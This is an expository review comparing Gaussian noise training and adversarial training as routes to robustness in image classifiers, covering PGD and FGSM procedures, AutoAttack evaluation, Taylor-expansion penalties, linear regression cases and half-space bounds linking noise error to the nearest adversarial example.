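# Training with Gaussian Noise and Adversarial Training as Routes to Robustness

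## Training on random noise and training on attacks

Noise training and adversarial training are two ways to make a classifier robust, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the classifier's answer. Both alter the training inputs but keep the labels. Noise training adds random numbers to each input. Adversarial training attacks each input by searching for the small change that most increases the classifier's error, then trains on the changed input it finds. Most of the research is on images, so this section uses image classifiers as its example.

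### How an image classifier learns

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. CIFAR-10, a dataset used throughout this research, holds 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 × 32 pixels, so it is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network turns this list into one score per class (a logit) and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's parameters, which are often millions of adjustable numbers. In the formulas below, θ denotes all the parameters together.

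The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong a network with parameters θ is on an image x whose correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the network's scores to probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. It is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and very large when the network is confident and wrong. Training goes through the images in small batches, for example 128 at a time. For each batch, the computer runs the network forward to get the loss and backward to get the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. It then adjusts θ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

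Standard training gives a network a low average loss on images like those in the training set, but it doesn't address what happens when an image is changed slightly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that a network with a low average loss can still misclassify an image that differs imperceptibly from one it classifies correctly.

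### The two procedures

Noise training adds one step to the recipe. For every image in the batch the computer draws a change δ, which on CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 independent random numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. In symbols, δ comes from N(0, σ²I). The computer adds δ to the image and trains on the sum, with the original label. The objective is

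min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where E stands for the average over images and over noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, use this objective with one practical addition: they clip every noisy pixel value back into the range from 0 to 1. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, drew new noise for each image in every batch, so that the same photograph comes back with different grain on each pass through the data. Keeping the label assumes that a frog under noise is still recognisably a frog, which is safe for mild noise and less so for heavy noise.

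Adversarial training replaces the average over δ with a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here ε is the attack radius and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in some norm. Most work uses either the ℓ2 norm, which is Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attack alter every pixel value at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. An ℓ2 radius limits the overall size of the change, so an attack can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

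No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, because the loss around an image has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ limit, one training step runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding θ fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
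4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or has left the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update θ on the altered image with the original label.

On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. In the ℓ2 version, step 3 follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds ε.

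This procedure solves the stated problem only if PGD finds a point close to the worst one, and the evidence that it does is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, though isolated higher peaks could still exist. The update of θ also lacks a full guarantee. Danskin's theorem shows that a descent step using the gradient at the true maximum lowers the worst-case loss, but it assumes a smoothness that common networks lack, and PGD reaches only an approximate maximum. In practice, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

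Adversarial training takes far more computation than training with noise. Noise training adds only a random draw to the ordinary forward and backward pass, which takes almost no extra computation. Seven-step PGD adds seven forward and backward passes, so each training step takes about eight times the computation. With ten attack steps, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured a tenfold difference in time. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is a faster attack that takes a single step of size ε, so it roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong and Rice, 2020) found that FGSM from a random start trains networks as robust as PGD does. It also identified a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the one-step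 attack but remains vulnerable to PGD.

### Chance variation and an opponent

Random noise represents accidental corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, note that Gaussian noise appears in photographs taken in low light, and that bit errors can cause a related speckling. Nobody chooses such noise to fool a particular network, so the relevant measure is how often the network fails. Rusak and colleagues argue that in many applications accidental corruption is a more relevant concern than deliberate attacks. For example, a self-driving car should cope with hail and with small pixel defects in its sensors.

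Someone trying to get a file past a malware detector needs only one input that works, and can search for it. A failure rate of one in a million under random noise doesn't protect the detector if the attacker can follow the gradient to a failure.

Ford and colleagues define both kinds of robustness in terms of the error set, the set of all inputs that a network misclassifies. Robustness to noise is the probability that a randomly perturbed image falls outside the error set, so it depends on how much of the space around the image the errors fill. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image lies more than ε from the nearest point of the error set.

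Goodfellow and colleagues had already explained why random noise is an inefficient way to prepare for attacks. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attack that shifts every pixel by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the score by εmn, which is large when n is large even if ε is tiny. Random noise with mean zero pushes the score up as often as down, so its expected effect is zero. Many noisy training images are therefore no harder to classify than the clean ones, and some are easier. On this view, adversarial training searches the possible noisy versions of an image for ones that are very hard to classify correctly.

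Their control experiment fits the argument. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network trained with neither noise nor adversarial examples misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. The error rate was 86.2% after training with a random shift of plus or minus ε on each pixel, 90.4% after training with uniform noise between −ε and ε, and 17.9% after adversarial training. However, the noise was not Gaussian, and the test used the same one-step attack as the adversarial training, which favours adversarial training.

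### Why σ and ε are on different scales

Both σ and ε give the size of a change to the pixels, but they are not directly comparable, because σ describes the noise in a single coordinate rather than in the whole image. The length of the whole noise vector is the square root of the sum of n squared draws, one per coordinate. Each squared draw averages σ², so the length is close to σ√n. In high dimensions the length varies little relative to its size, because its standard deviation stays near σ/√2 however large n becomes. For σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues give a typical length of 5.54. The standard deviation is about 0.07.

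The ℓ2 attacks on the same images are far shorter. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 at 0.5. Noise with σ = 0.1 is about eleven times as long, even though 0.1 is less than 0.5. Noise of length 0.5 would need a σ of roughly 0.009, or a little over two steps on the 255-step scale.

Converting between noise levels and attack limits is no easier with the ℓ∞ norm. An attack that changes every coordinate by the full 8/255 (about 0.031) has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Noise with σ = 0.1 changes about three quarters of the coordinates by more than 0.031, so it exceeds the ℓ∞ limit too. The noise's ℓ2 length also grows with image size. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a common format for the larger ImageNet dataset, the same σ gives a length of about 38.8. Length also doesn't determine which change is harder to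 withstand, because an attack's direction is chosen rather than random.

Nearly all the noise at a fixed σ lands in a thin shell at distance σ√n from the image. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that a low average loss on that shell does not guarantee a low loss at the points inside it. Adversarial training covers the whole ball of radius ε, at least in its stated objective.

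### Settings that change the results

"Training with Gaussian noise" often means different things in different studies. Ford and colleagues added noise to every image and drew σ uniformly between zero and an upper bound, so their networks also trained on nearly clean images. Rusak and colleagues either fixed σ or picked it from a small set of values, and left half of each batch clean to preserve accuracy on clean images.

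Kireev and colleagues found that such choices matter a good deal. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image and then measured its loss at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose on both sides, so the network did worse on clean images than on images with the amount of noise it had trained on. They call this σ-overfitting. A network trained with σ = 0.1 on half of each batch largely avoided it. The two networks differed in both σ and the share of clean images, so the loss curves alone do not isolate the cause, though including clean images is a natural way to improve performance near zero noise. Adversarial training did not have this problem and worked about equally well with attacks on all or half of the batch.

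The most important setting in adversarial training is ε. The usual ℓ∞ value on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which suits tests against attacks of that size. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, training with a radius of 1/255 raised accuracy on blurred, foggy and otherwise corrupted images well above that of ordinary training, while 8/255 left it slightly below. Researchers who try only the standard radius can therefore wrongly conclude that adversarial training does not help with corrupted images.

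Some comparisons also limit the size of the noise. Zhang and colleagues kept all training noise, including Gaussian noise, within the same radius as the attacks, which was 8/255 for every dataset except MNIST. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it also makes the noise much weaker than in studies that use σ = 0.1 or more with no limit on its length.

### Measures of accuracy

Robustness has several measures, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

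| Measure | Change to the test images | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | None | Share of images classified correctly |
| Noise accuracy | Random perturbation | Share of perturbed images classified correctly |
| Probabilistic robustness | Many random perturbations of each image | Probability that the prediction stays correct |
| Corruption accuracy | A fixed set of effects such as blur, fog, noise and compression | Average accuracy over effects and severities |
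| Attacked accuracy | A stated attack within radius ε | Share of images still classified correctly |

Probabilistic robustness can be higher than noise accuracy because many studies average it only over images that the network classifies correctly when clean. Zhang and colleagues do this, using 100 random perturbations per image, but compute attacked accuracy over all test images. If a network classifies 80% of clean images correctly, and classifies those same images correctly 99% of the time with noise added, its probabilistic robustness is 99%, but its noise accuracy is only about 79%, plus the occasional image that it classifies correctly only with noise.

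Attacked accuracy is only an upper limit on true robustness, because an image counts as correct whenever the attack fails, even if the attack missed a harmful change. Proofs supply a lower limit. One such method, randomized smoothing, classifies an image by the most common prediction over many noisy copies and yields a certified radius around it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated figures to PGD itself. Its fixed step size is often a poor choice. Also, when a network gives almost all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying every logit by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions. Such failures, in which the network's errors remain but the attack cannot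 find them, are called gradient masking.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm with a loss built from ratios of differences between logits, which rescaling cannot affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

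AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if all four of its attacks fail. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy was 79.7% accurate under the first attack alone and 40.2% accurate under all four. Across 49 published networks with no random component, AutoAttack measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported for all but one, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

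Croce and colleagues adopted AutoAttack as the standard test for RobustBench. They exclude networks with random components because randomness can make an attack fail without removing the network's errors. A network trained on noise is still eligible for the leaderboard, as long as it doesn't add fresh noise to each input at test time.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticizes the standard radius of 8/255. It argues that AutoAttack at this radius alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, which would stop most such attacks in practice. However, AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, so a high detection rate is weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who knows about them.

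## Theory: what each method penalises

For small changes to the input, both training objectives reduce to the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how the loss varies near each training image. To derive the two penalties, fix the parameters θ and the label y, and write ℓ(x) for the loss at an image x with n coordinates. A Taylor expansion approximates the loss at a nearby point:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·δ + ½ δᵀ∇²ℓ(x)δ.

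The gradient ∇ℓ(x) lists the slope of the loss along each pixel coordinate. The Hessian ∇²ℓ(x) is an n × n table of second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves.

### The average loss under noise

Noise training averages this expression over δ. Every noise coordinate has mean zero, so the slope term disappears. In the curvature term, the product of two different noise coordinates also averages to zero, because they are independent, while the square of each coordinate averages σ². This leaves

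E[ℓ(x + δ)] ≈ ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) tr ∇²ℓ(x),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. In other words, noise training penalises the curvature of the loss, added up over all n coordinate directions. A slope in the loss costs nothing by itself.

The slope term disappears only if the noise has mean zero. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) applies the same expansion to impulse noise, which overwrites randomly chosen pixels. The average change is then the probability of corruption times the expected difference between the noisy and the clean image, so the slope term remains. The paper bounds this term by a penalty on the size of the gradient. However, the term can be negative, so training could also reduce it by making the loss decrease in the average direction of the noise. Clipping has a milder effect of the same kind on Gaussian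 noise. When values are clipped at 0, noise can only brighten a black pixel, so the average change there is positive.

### Bishop's result

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what the noise penalty means for the network's output. Take the squared error ℓ = (f − t)², where f(x) is the output and t the target. The expansion becomes

E[ℓ(x + δ)] ≈ (f − t)² + σ²‖∇f‖² + σ²(f − t) tr ∇²f.

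The middle term penalises steep slopes in the output. The last term has no lower limit, so a training algorithm that minimised it directly could keep lowering it without converging.

Bishop showed that the last term has no effect on the best network at this order of approximation. Without noise, the function that minimises the squared error outputs the average target for each input. A penalty of order σ² moves the output away from that average by an amount of order σ², so the average of f − t over the targets that can occur at x is also of order σ². The last term has a further factor of σ², so it is of order σ⁴ and drops out. The remaining term penalises the squared first derivatives of the output. This is a form of Tikhonov regularization, a long-established way to favour smooth solutions in fitting problems.

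The result requires small noise with mean zero, equal variance in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. The derivation also assumes a very large dataset and a network flexible enough to represent the average target. Individual errors can be large, as long as they average out at each input. The two objectives are equivalent only at the minimum, so a network partway through training can receive different gradients from them.

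Bishop also covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The penalty becomes (σ²/2)‖∇p‖² / [p(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability. If p is the sigmoid of a logit a, then ∇p = p(1 − p)∇a, and the penalty equals (σ²/2) p(1 − p)‖∇a‖². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Small noise therefore flattens the logit much more around images the network is unsure about than around those it classifies confidently.

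### The worst loss within a radius

An attack chooses δ, so the slope term no longer cancels. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive the penalty from this term alone. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best δ points along the gradient and raises the loss by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best δ moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its slope's sign, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes (the ℓ1 norm). In general,

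max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\*,

where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm, defined as the largest value that ∇ℓ(x)·δ can take when δ has size 1. If half of the training loss comes from clean images, the penalty has weight ε/2. With ℓ2 attacks this matches double backpropagation, a method that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

The attack penalty is linear in ε, while the noise penalty is quadratic in σ. Halving ε halves the attack penalty, but halving σ cuts the noise penalty to a quarter, so noise loses its effect much faster as the changes get smaller. Noise also spreads its change over all n directions and penalises the curvature in each, while an attack puts its whole change into one direction, which differs between images and shifts as the network learns.

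Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the estimate by Goodfellow and colleagues that an attack on a linear score shifts it by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows like √n rather than n, because networks usually start training with weights whose variance is 1/n, which makes m shrink like 1/√n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds at the start of training for almost all common feedforward architectures. In their experiments, this growth persisted after both ordinary training and PGD training, and faded only with stronger regularisation.

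### Linear regression, worked exactly

In linear regression both objectives have exact formulas. Let the prediction be w·x and the residual r = y − w·x. Noise changes the residual to r − w·δ, and w·δ has mean zero and variance σ²‖w‖². The expected squared error is therefore

r² + σ²‖w‖².

This is ridge regression, the standard method of shrinking weights by penalising their squared length, with strength σ². For an ℓ2 attack, Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use the formula

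(|r| + ε‖w‖)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖².

With r = ‖w‖ = 1 and σ = ε = 0.1, noise raises the squared error from 1 to 1.01 and the attack raises it to 1.21. The difference of 0.20 comes from the middle term, which depends on the residual. At r = 0, both methods give a squared error of 0.01. Setting σ equal to ε also favours noise in this comparison, because the noise is then typically √n times as long as the attack. On an input with 3,072 coordinates, noise of length 0.1 has σ ≈ 0.0018 and raises the squared error by only about 0.000003.

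The middle term makes the two methods shrink weights differently. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a single data point, where y = 1 and x has length 1. The best w is then a multiple of x, w = ax. Adversarial training minimises |1 − a| + ε|a|. The minimum is at a = 1, a perfect fit, when ε is below 1, and jumps to a = 0 when ε is above 1. Noise training minimises (1 − a)² + σ²a², which gives a = 1/(1 + σ²). This is 0.99 for σ = 0.1 and 0.5 for σ = 1, so noise training shrinks the weight gradually as σ grows and never fits the point exactly.

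The same thing happens with more data. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when a model has more parameters than data points, and the data points are linearly independent, adversarial training fits the training data perfectly for every ε up to a threshold. Among all the perfect fits, it picks the one with the smallest weights in the dual norm. In simulations with 60 data points and 200 features, the training error fell abruptly at the predicted threshold. Ridge regression, by contrast, approaches a perfect fit only as its penalty goes to zero. An ℓ∞ attack replaces ‖w‖ with the ℓ1 norm, and the solutions closely resemble those of the Lasso, a method that sets many weights to exactly zero. Gaussian noise with equal variance in every feature always leads to the ridge penalty. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends the adversarial results to kernel methods, which fit a linear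 model to transformed inputs.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, describes how the adversarial penalty changes during training. The model is linear regression on Gaussian inputs in very high dimension, trained by stochastic gradient descent with a new example at each step. On average, each step under attack behaves like a step of ridge regression whose strength depends on how well the model currently fits. If s is the root-mean-square error, the strength is

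λ = (ε² + cε·s/‖w‖) / (1 + cε·‖w‖/s), with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

For ε = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 1, this gives a strength of 0.083 when s = 1, 0.01 when s = 0.1, and 0.0012 when s = 0.01. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a strength of 0.01 for every s. An attack therefore shrinks the weights much more than noise while the model fits poorly, and less than noise once s falls below ε‖w‖. If the ratio of ‖w‖ to s settles, the weights end at the ridge solution for the final value of λ. This solution removes most of the weight in directions where the inputs vary little, but leaves the weights close to their true values where the inputs vary a lot.

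Much of the extra error from adversarial training comes from a small set of perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses an objective that ignores a chosen fraction ρ of the possible perturbations and takes the worst loss among the rest. In linear regression with independent Gaussian features, this objective's extra error shrinks like 1/√n for any fixed ρ above zero. With ρ = 0, the full worst case, the extra error doesn't vanish as the dimension grows.

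### Why the gap grows with dimension

For example, if a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 equal weights and ‖w‖₂ = 1, each weight is about 0.018. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255 moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights, or about 1.74. Noise with σ = 8/255 moves it by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, or about 0.03. The attack's effect is √3,072, or about 55, times that standard deviation.

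Suppose the loss is logistic (cross-entropy for two classes) and the classifier gives an image a score of 1, where a positive score is correct. The clean loss is 0.313. Noise raises the average loss by about 0.0001. The attack pushes the score down to −0.74, so the classifier gets the image wrong and the loss rises to 1.13.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure the same gap as a distance. Let D be the shortest Euclidean distance from an image to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In n dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path, so only about 1/√n of each unit of movement goes towards the boundary. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary along a random direction is therefore of the order of √n·D.

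Noise starts to reach the decision boundary when its standard deviation σ is comparable to D, the length of the shortest attack. The noise vector has length σ√n, so it is then √n times longer than that attack. For a flat boundary, the error rate under noise depends only on D/σ.

Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation of size about √(n/m)·D. If m is 1% of n, that is ten times D, which can still be too small to see in a large image. An attacker who can search even a small share of the directions therefore removes most of the protection that randomness gives.

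For nonlinear classifiers, the result requires nearly flat boundaries. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ of the boundary between two classes using the largest ball that fits on each side and touches the boundary at a given point. The curvature is the inverse of the smallest such radius over all points and both sides. The result requires κ times the input's distance to that boundary to be at most 0.2·m/n, divided by a constant that is close to 1 when m is large. For m/n = 1/100, the smallest radius must be at least about 500 times the distance. The condition is far stricter for a single random direction. In all cases, the condition applies only to boundaries with classes close enough to affect the result, and it does not restrict the sharp corners where several classes meet.

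They tested the formula on four ordinary image networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces from n/4 down to n/100 dimensions. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. This is good evidence for the √(n/m) rule over that range, though it does not cover the case of a single random direction. The evidence on curvature is less direct. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat away from the corners, but κ is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

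### Where the approximations fail

The noise formula keeps only terms up to σ², and training noise is often too large for that approximation. At σ = 0.1, noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of 5.54, and a quadratic fitted at the clean image may not describe the loss that far away. Kireev and colleagues note that both methods are equivalent to gradient regularisation only for sufficiently small σ and ε, and found that gradient regularisation doesn't reproduce the gains of either method on corrupted images.

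The attack formula is inaccurate when the loss curves within the radius. In the logistic example above, it predicts a loss of 0.78 after the attack, but the true value is 1.13. It also fails on examples that a model fits perfectly. In linear regression with r = 0, the gradient of the squared error is zero, so the formula predicts no penalty, while the exact penalty is ε²‖w‖². Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms could dominate for attacks of realistic size. But in their experiments, the average gradient size tracked vulnerability closely, and penalising the gradient helped even against attacks with many steps.

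Networks with kinks cause a different problem. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at z = 0, where it doesn't exist. The Taylor formula therefore treats each unit as straight and misses the bend. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, use an exact formula for the average output. If z has mean μ and standard deviation s, the average is

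μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard Gaussian. At the kink, where μ = 0, noise raises the average output from 0 to about 0.4s. This is linear in s, whereas a smooth function would give a quadratic effect. At μ = 3s the increase is only 0.0004s, so the bend matters only for inputs close to it. Over a whole dataset the effect can still be roughly quadratic, because the share of inputs that lie close to the kink is itself proportional to s.

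*Noisy Feature Mixup* (Lim, Erichson and colleagues, 2021) also assumes smoothness. It studies training on blends of two images, or of their internal representations, with noise added. For twice-differentiable functions, its expansion splits the noise penalty into a gradient part and a curvature part, as Bishop's does. A second theorem shows that the combined training loss is approximately an upper bound on an adversarial loss plus a further penalty. The attack radius in that theorem comes from the blending and does not depend on the noise level, so the theorem does not show that noise training limits the damage from attacks. The theorem also assumes that the network has no curvature at the training points and already classifies all of them correctly.

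### Computing the average without sampling

Noise training estimates an average from random draws, which can take many passes through the data. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) noted this drawback in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. They related training with noise to a change in the gain, or steepness, of the network's sigmoid units, since averaging a sigmoid over noise makes it less steep.

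Bishop offered two other substitutes, both valid only for small noise. One is to minimise the error plus the derivative penalty directly. The other is to train without noise and then apply a single computed correction to the weights, which requires the second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. Bishop's penalty uses derivatives with respect to the inputs. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares input noise with a "Jacobian penalty", but that penalty uses derivatives with respect to the network's inner weights, so the comparison does not test Bishop's result.

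Alfadly and colleagues add a different term to the clean loss. They average the network's output over noisy inputs and compute the loss of that average, rather than averaging the loss itself. They apply the exact ReLU formula to the first layer and treat the rest of the network as linear, which requires one extra forward pass. In tests with two small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this improved robustness to noise about as much as adding 3 to 21 times as much noisy data to the training set. Drawing fresh noise for every batch, as Ford and colleagues did, also avoids enlarging the dataset, so the method may save less compared with that approach.

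The loss of the average output is also a weaker target than the average loss. For the usual convex losses, it is a lower bound on the average loss by Jensen's inequality, so it can be low while the average loss is high. In linear regression, noise with mean zero leaves the average prediction unchanged, so the added term is still r² and the ridge penalty σ²‖w‖² disappears. For a smooth network with squared error and small noise, this loss keeps the curvature term σ²(f − t) tr ∇²f, which Bishop showed to be negligible at the minimum, but drops the slope penalty σ²‖∇f‖². The measured gains from using it must therefore come from something other than Bishop's penalty, such as the bends in the ReLUs or noise too large for the expansion.

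## Theory: how errors in noise relate to the nearest error

A linear classifier's error rate under Gaussian noise depends only on the boundary's distance relative to σ, so its error rate on noisy copies of an image can be used to calculate the length of the shortest attack on that image. Building on this relation, Ford and colleagues argued that networks that still make mistakes in Gaussian noise should be expected to be vulnerable to tiny attacks. Many researchers had found it surprising that such attacks could fool accurate networks.

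### The half-space formula

Take an image that a linear classifier gets right, and let d be the Euclidean distance from the image to the nearest error. The errors fill the half-space on the far side of a flat boundary. Let u be the unit vector that points from the image straight at the boundary. Adding noise δ to the image causes an error when u·δ is greater than d. The rest of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't affect the classification.

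Since u·δ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws, it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and variance σ²‖u‖² = σ². The error rate in noise, μ, is therefore

μ = P(u·δ > d) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For μ below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative and d is positive. The certified radius in randomized smoothing has the same form.

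Ford and colleagues work through the case of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. In three dimensions, the nearest error would be just as far away, but a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

The distance d to the nearest error grows only slowly as the error rate falls. At σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.31 away when the error rate is 0.1%, and 0.48 away when the rate is one in a million. A linear classifier would have to fail on fewer than about three in ten million noisy copies for the nearest error to be more than 0.5 away, the ℓ2 radius that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

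Similar formulas appeared in earlier papers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived the √n gap between noise and attacks for linear classifiers, and Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended it to Gaussian noise with correlated coordinates. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that its variances add up to 1, the noise needed to cause errors exceeds the shortest attack by a factor of order ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖, where w is the classifier's weight vector. This factor is √n for independent noise with equal variances and 1 if all the noise lies along w.

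### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

A neural network's errors need not form a half-space, so Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for an error set of any shape. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) credits the first proof of this inequality to Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974. The name comes from an older result in geometry, that a disc has the shortest perimeter of all flat shapes with a given area. In the Gaussian version, probability replaces area and a half-space replaces the disc.

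Let x be a noisy copy of a fixed image, let E be the error set, and let μ be the probability that x lands in E. For every ε ≥ 0,

P(x lies within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ),

with equality when E is a half-space. Setting the left side to one half shows that, for μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error and at least 99.6% lie within 0.5, even though the network classifies 99% of the copies correctly. A different architecture or training method can avoid this only by lowering the error rate in noise. Ford and colleagues calculate that at σ = 0.6 the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the typical noisy image to be more than 5 away from an error.

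The limit on the median is the same expression as the half-space formula, but the two results are about distances from different points. The half-space formula gives the distance from the clean image and requires a flat boundary. The isoperimetric inequality holds for any boundary, but it limits the distance only from noisy copies, whereas attackers usually start from a clean image.

### Why high noise accuracy does not rule out a nearby error

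For example, suppose a network's only errors near a CIFAR-10 image form a flat slab that starts 0.05 from the image and is 0.001 thick. At σ = 0.1, about 0.35% of noisy copies land in the slab, so noise accuracy is about 99.65%. The half-space formula would place the nearest error 0.27 away, more than five times the true distance.

Noise would hit the slab even less often if the slab extended no more than σ to either side of the image along 20 of the other 3,071 directions. The noise stays within that range in all 20 directions about once in 2,000 draws, so the error rate would drop to less than two in a million. The formula would then place the nearest error 0.46 away, but an attacker who finds the actual nearest error would still need a change of only 0.05.

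The formula can also underestimate the distance to the nearest error. Suppose that a network misclassifies exactly those points that are more than 5.54 from the image. It gets about half of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, so the half-space formula gives a distance of zero, yet no attack shorter than 5.54 succeeds. Noise accuracy alone therefore does not determine how close the nearest error is to a clean image unless the boundary is nearly flat. Whether it is nearly flat has to be checked on real networks.

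### Measurements on trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They used PGD to search for the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1. If the boundary were flat, the distance to the nearest error would be 2.33 times the noise level. They compared ordinary networks, networks trained with noise of σ up to 0.4, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released.

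Most results lay close to the linear prediction. On average, both training methods increased the noise level a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training increased the tolerated noise level more, and adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the prediction, with errors farther from the clean images than expected from its noise accuracy. Better noise accuracy therefore cannot explain all of its gain against attacks. The size of the departure is uncertain because the search stopped at a distance of 1. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than measured.

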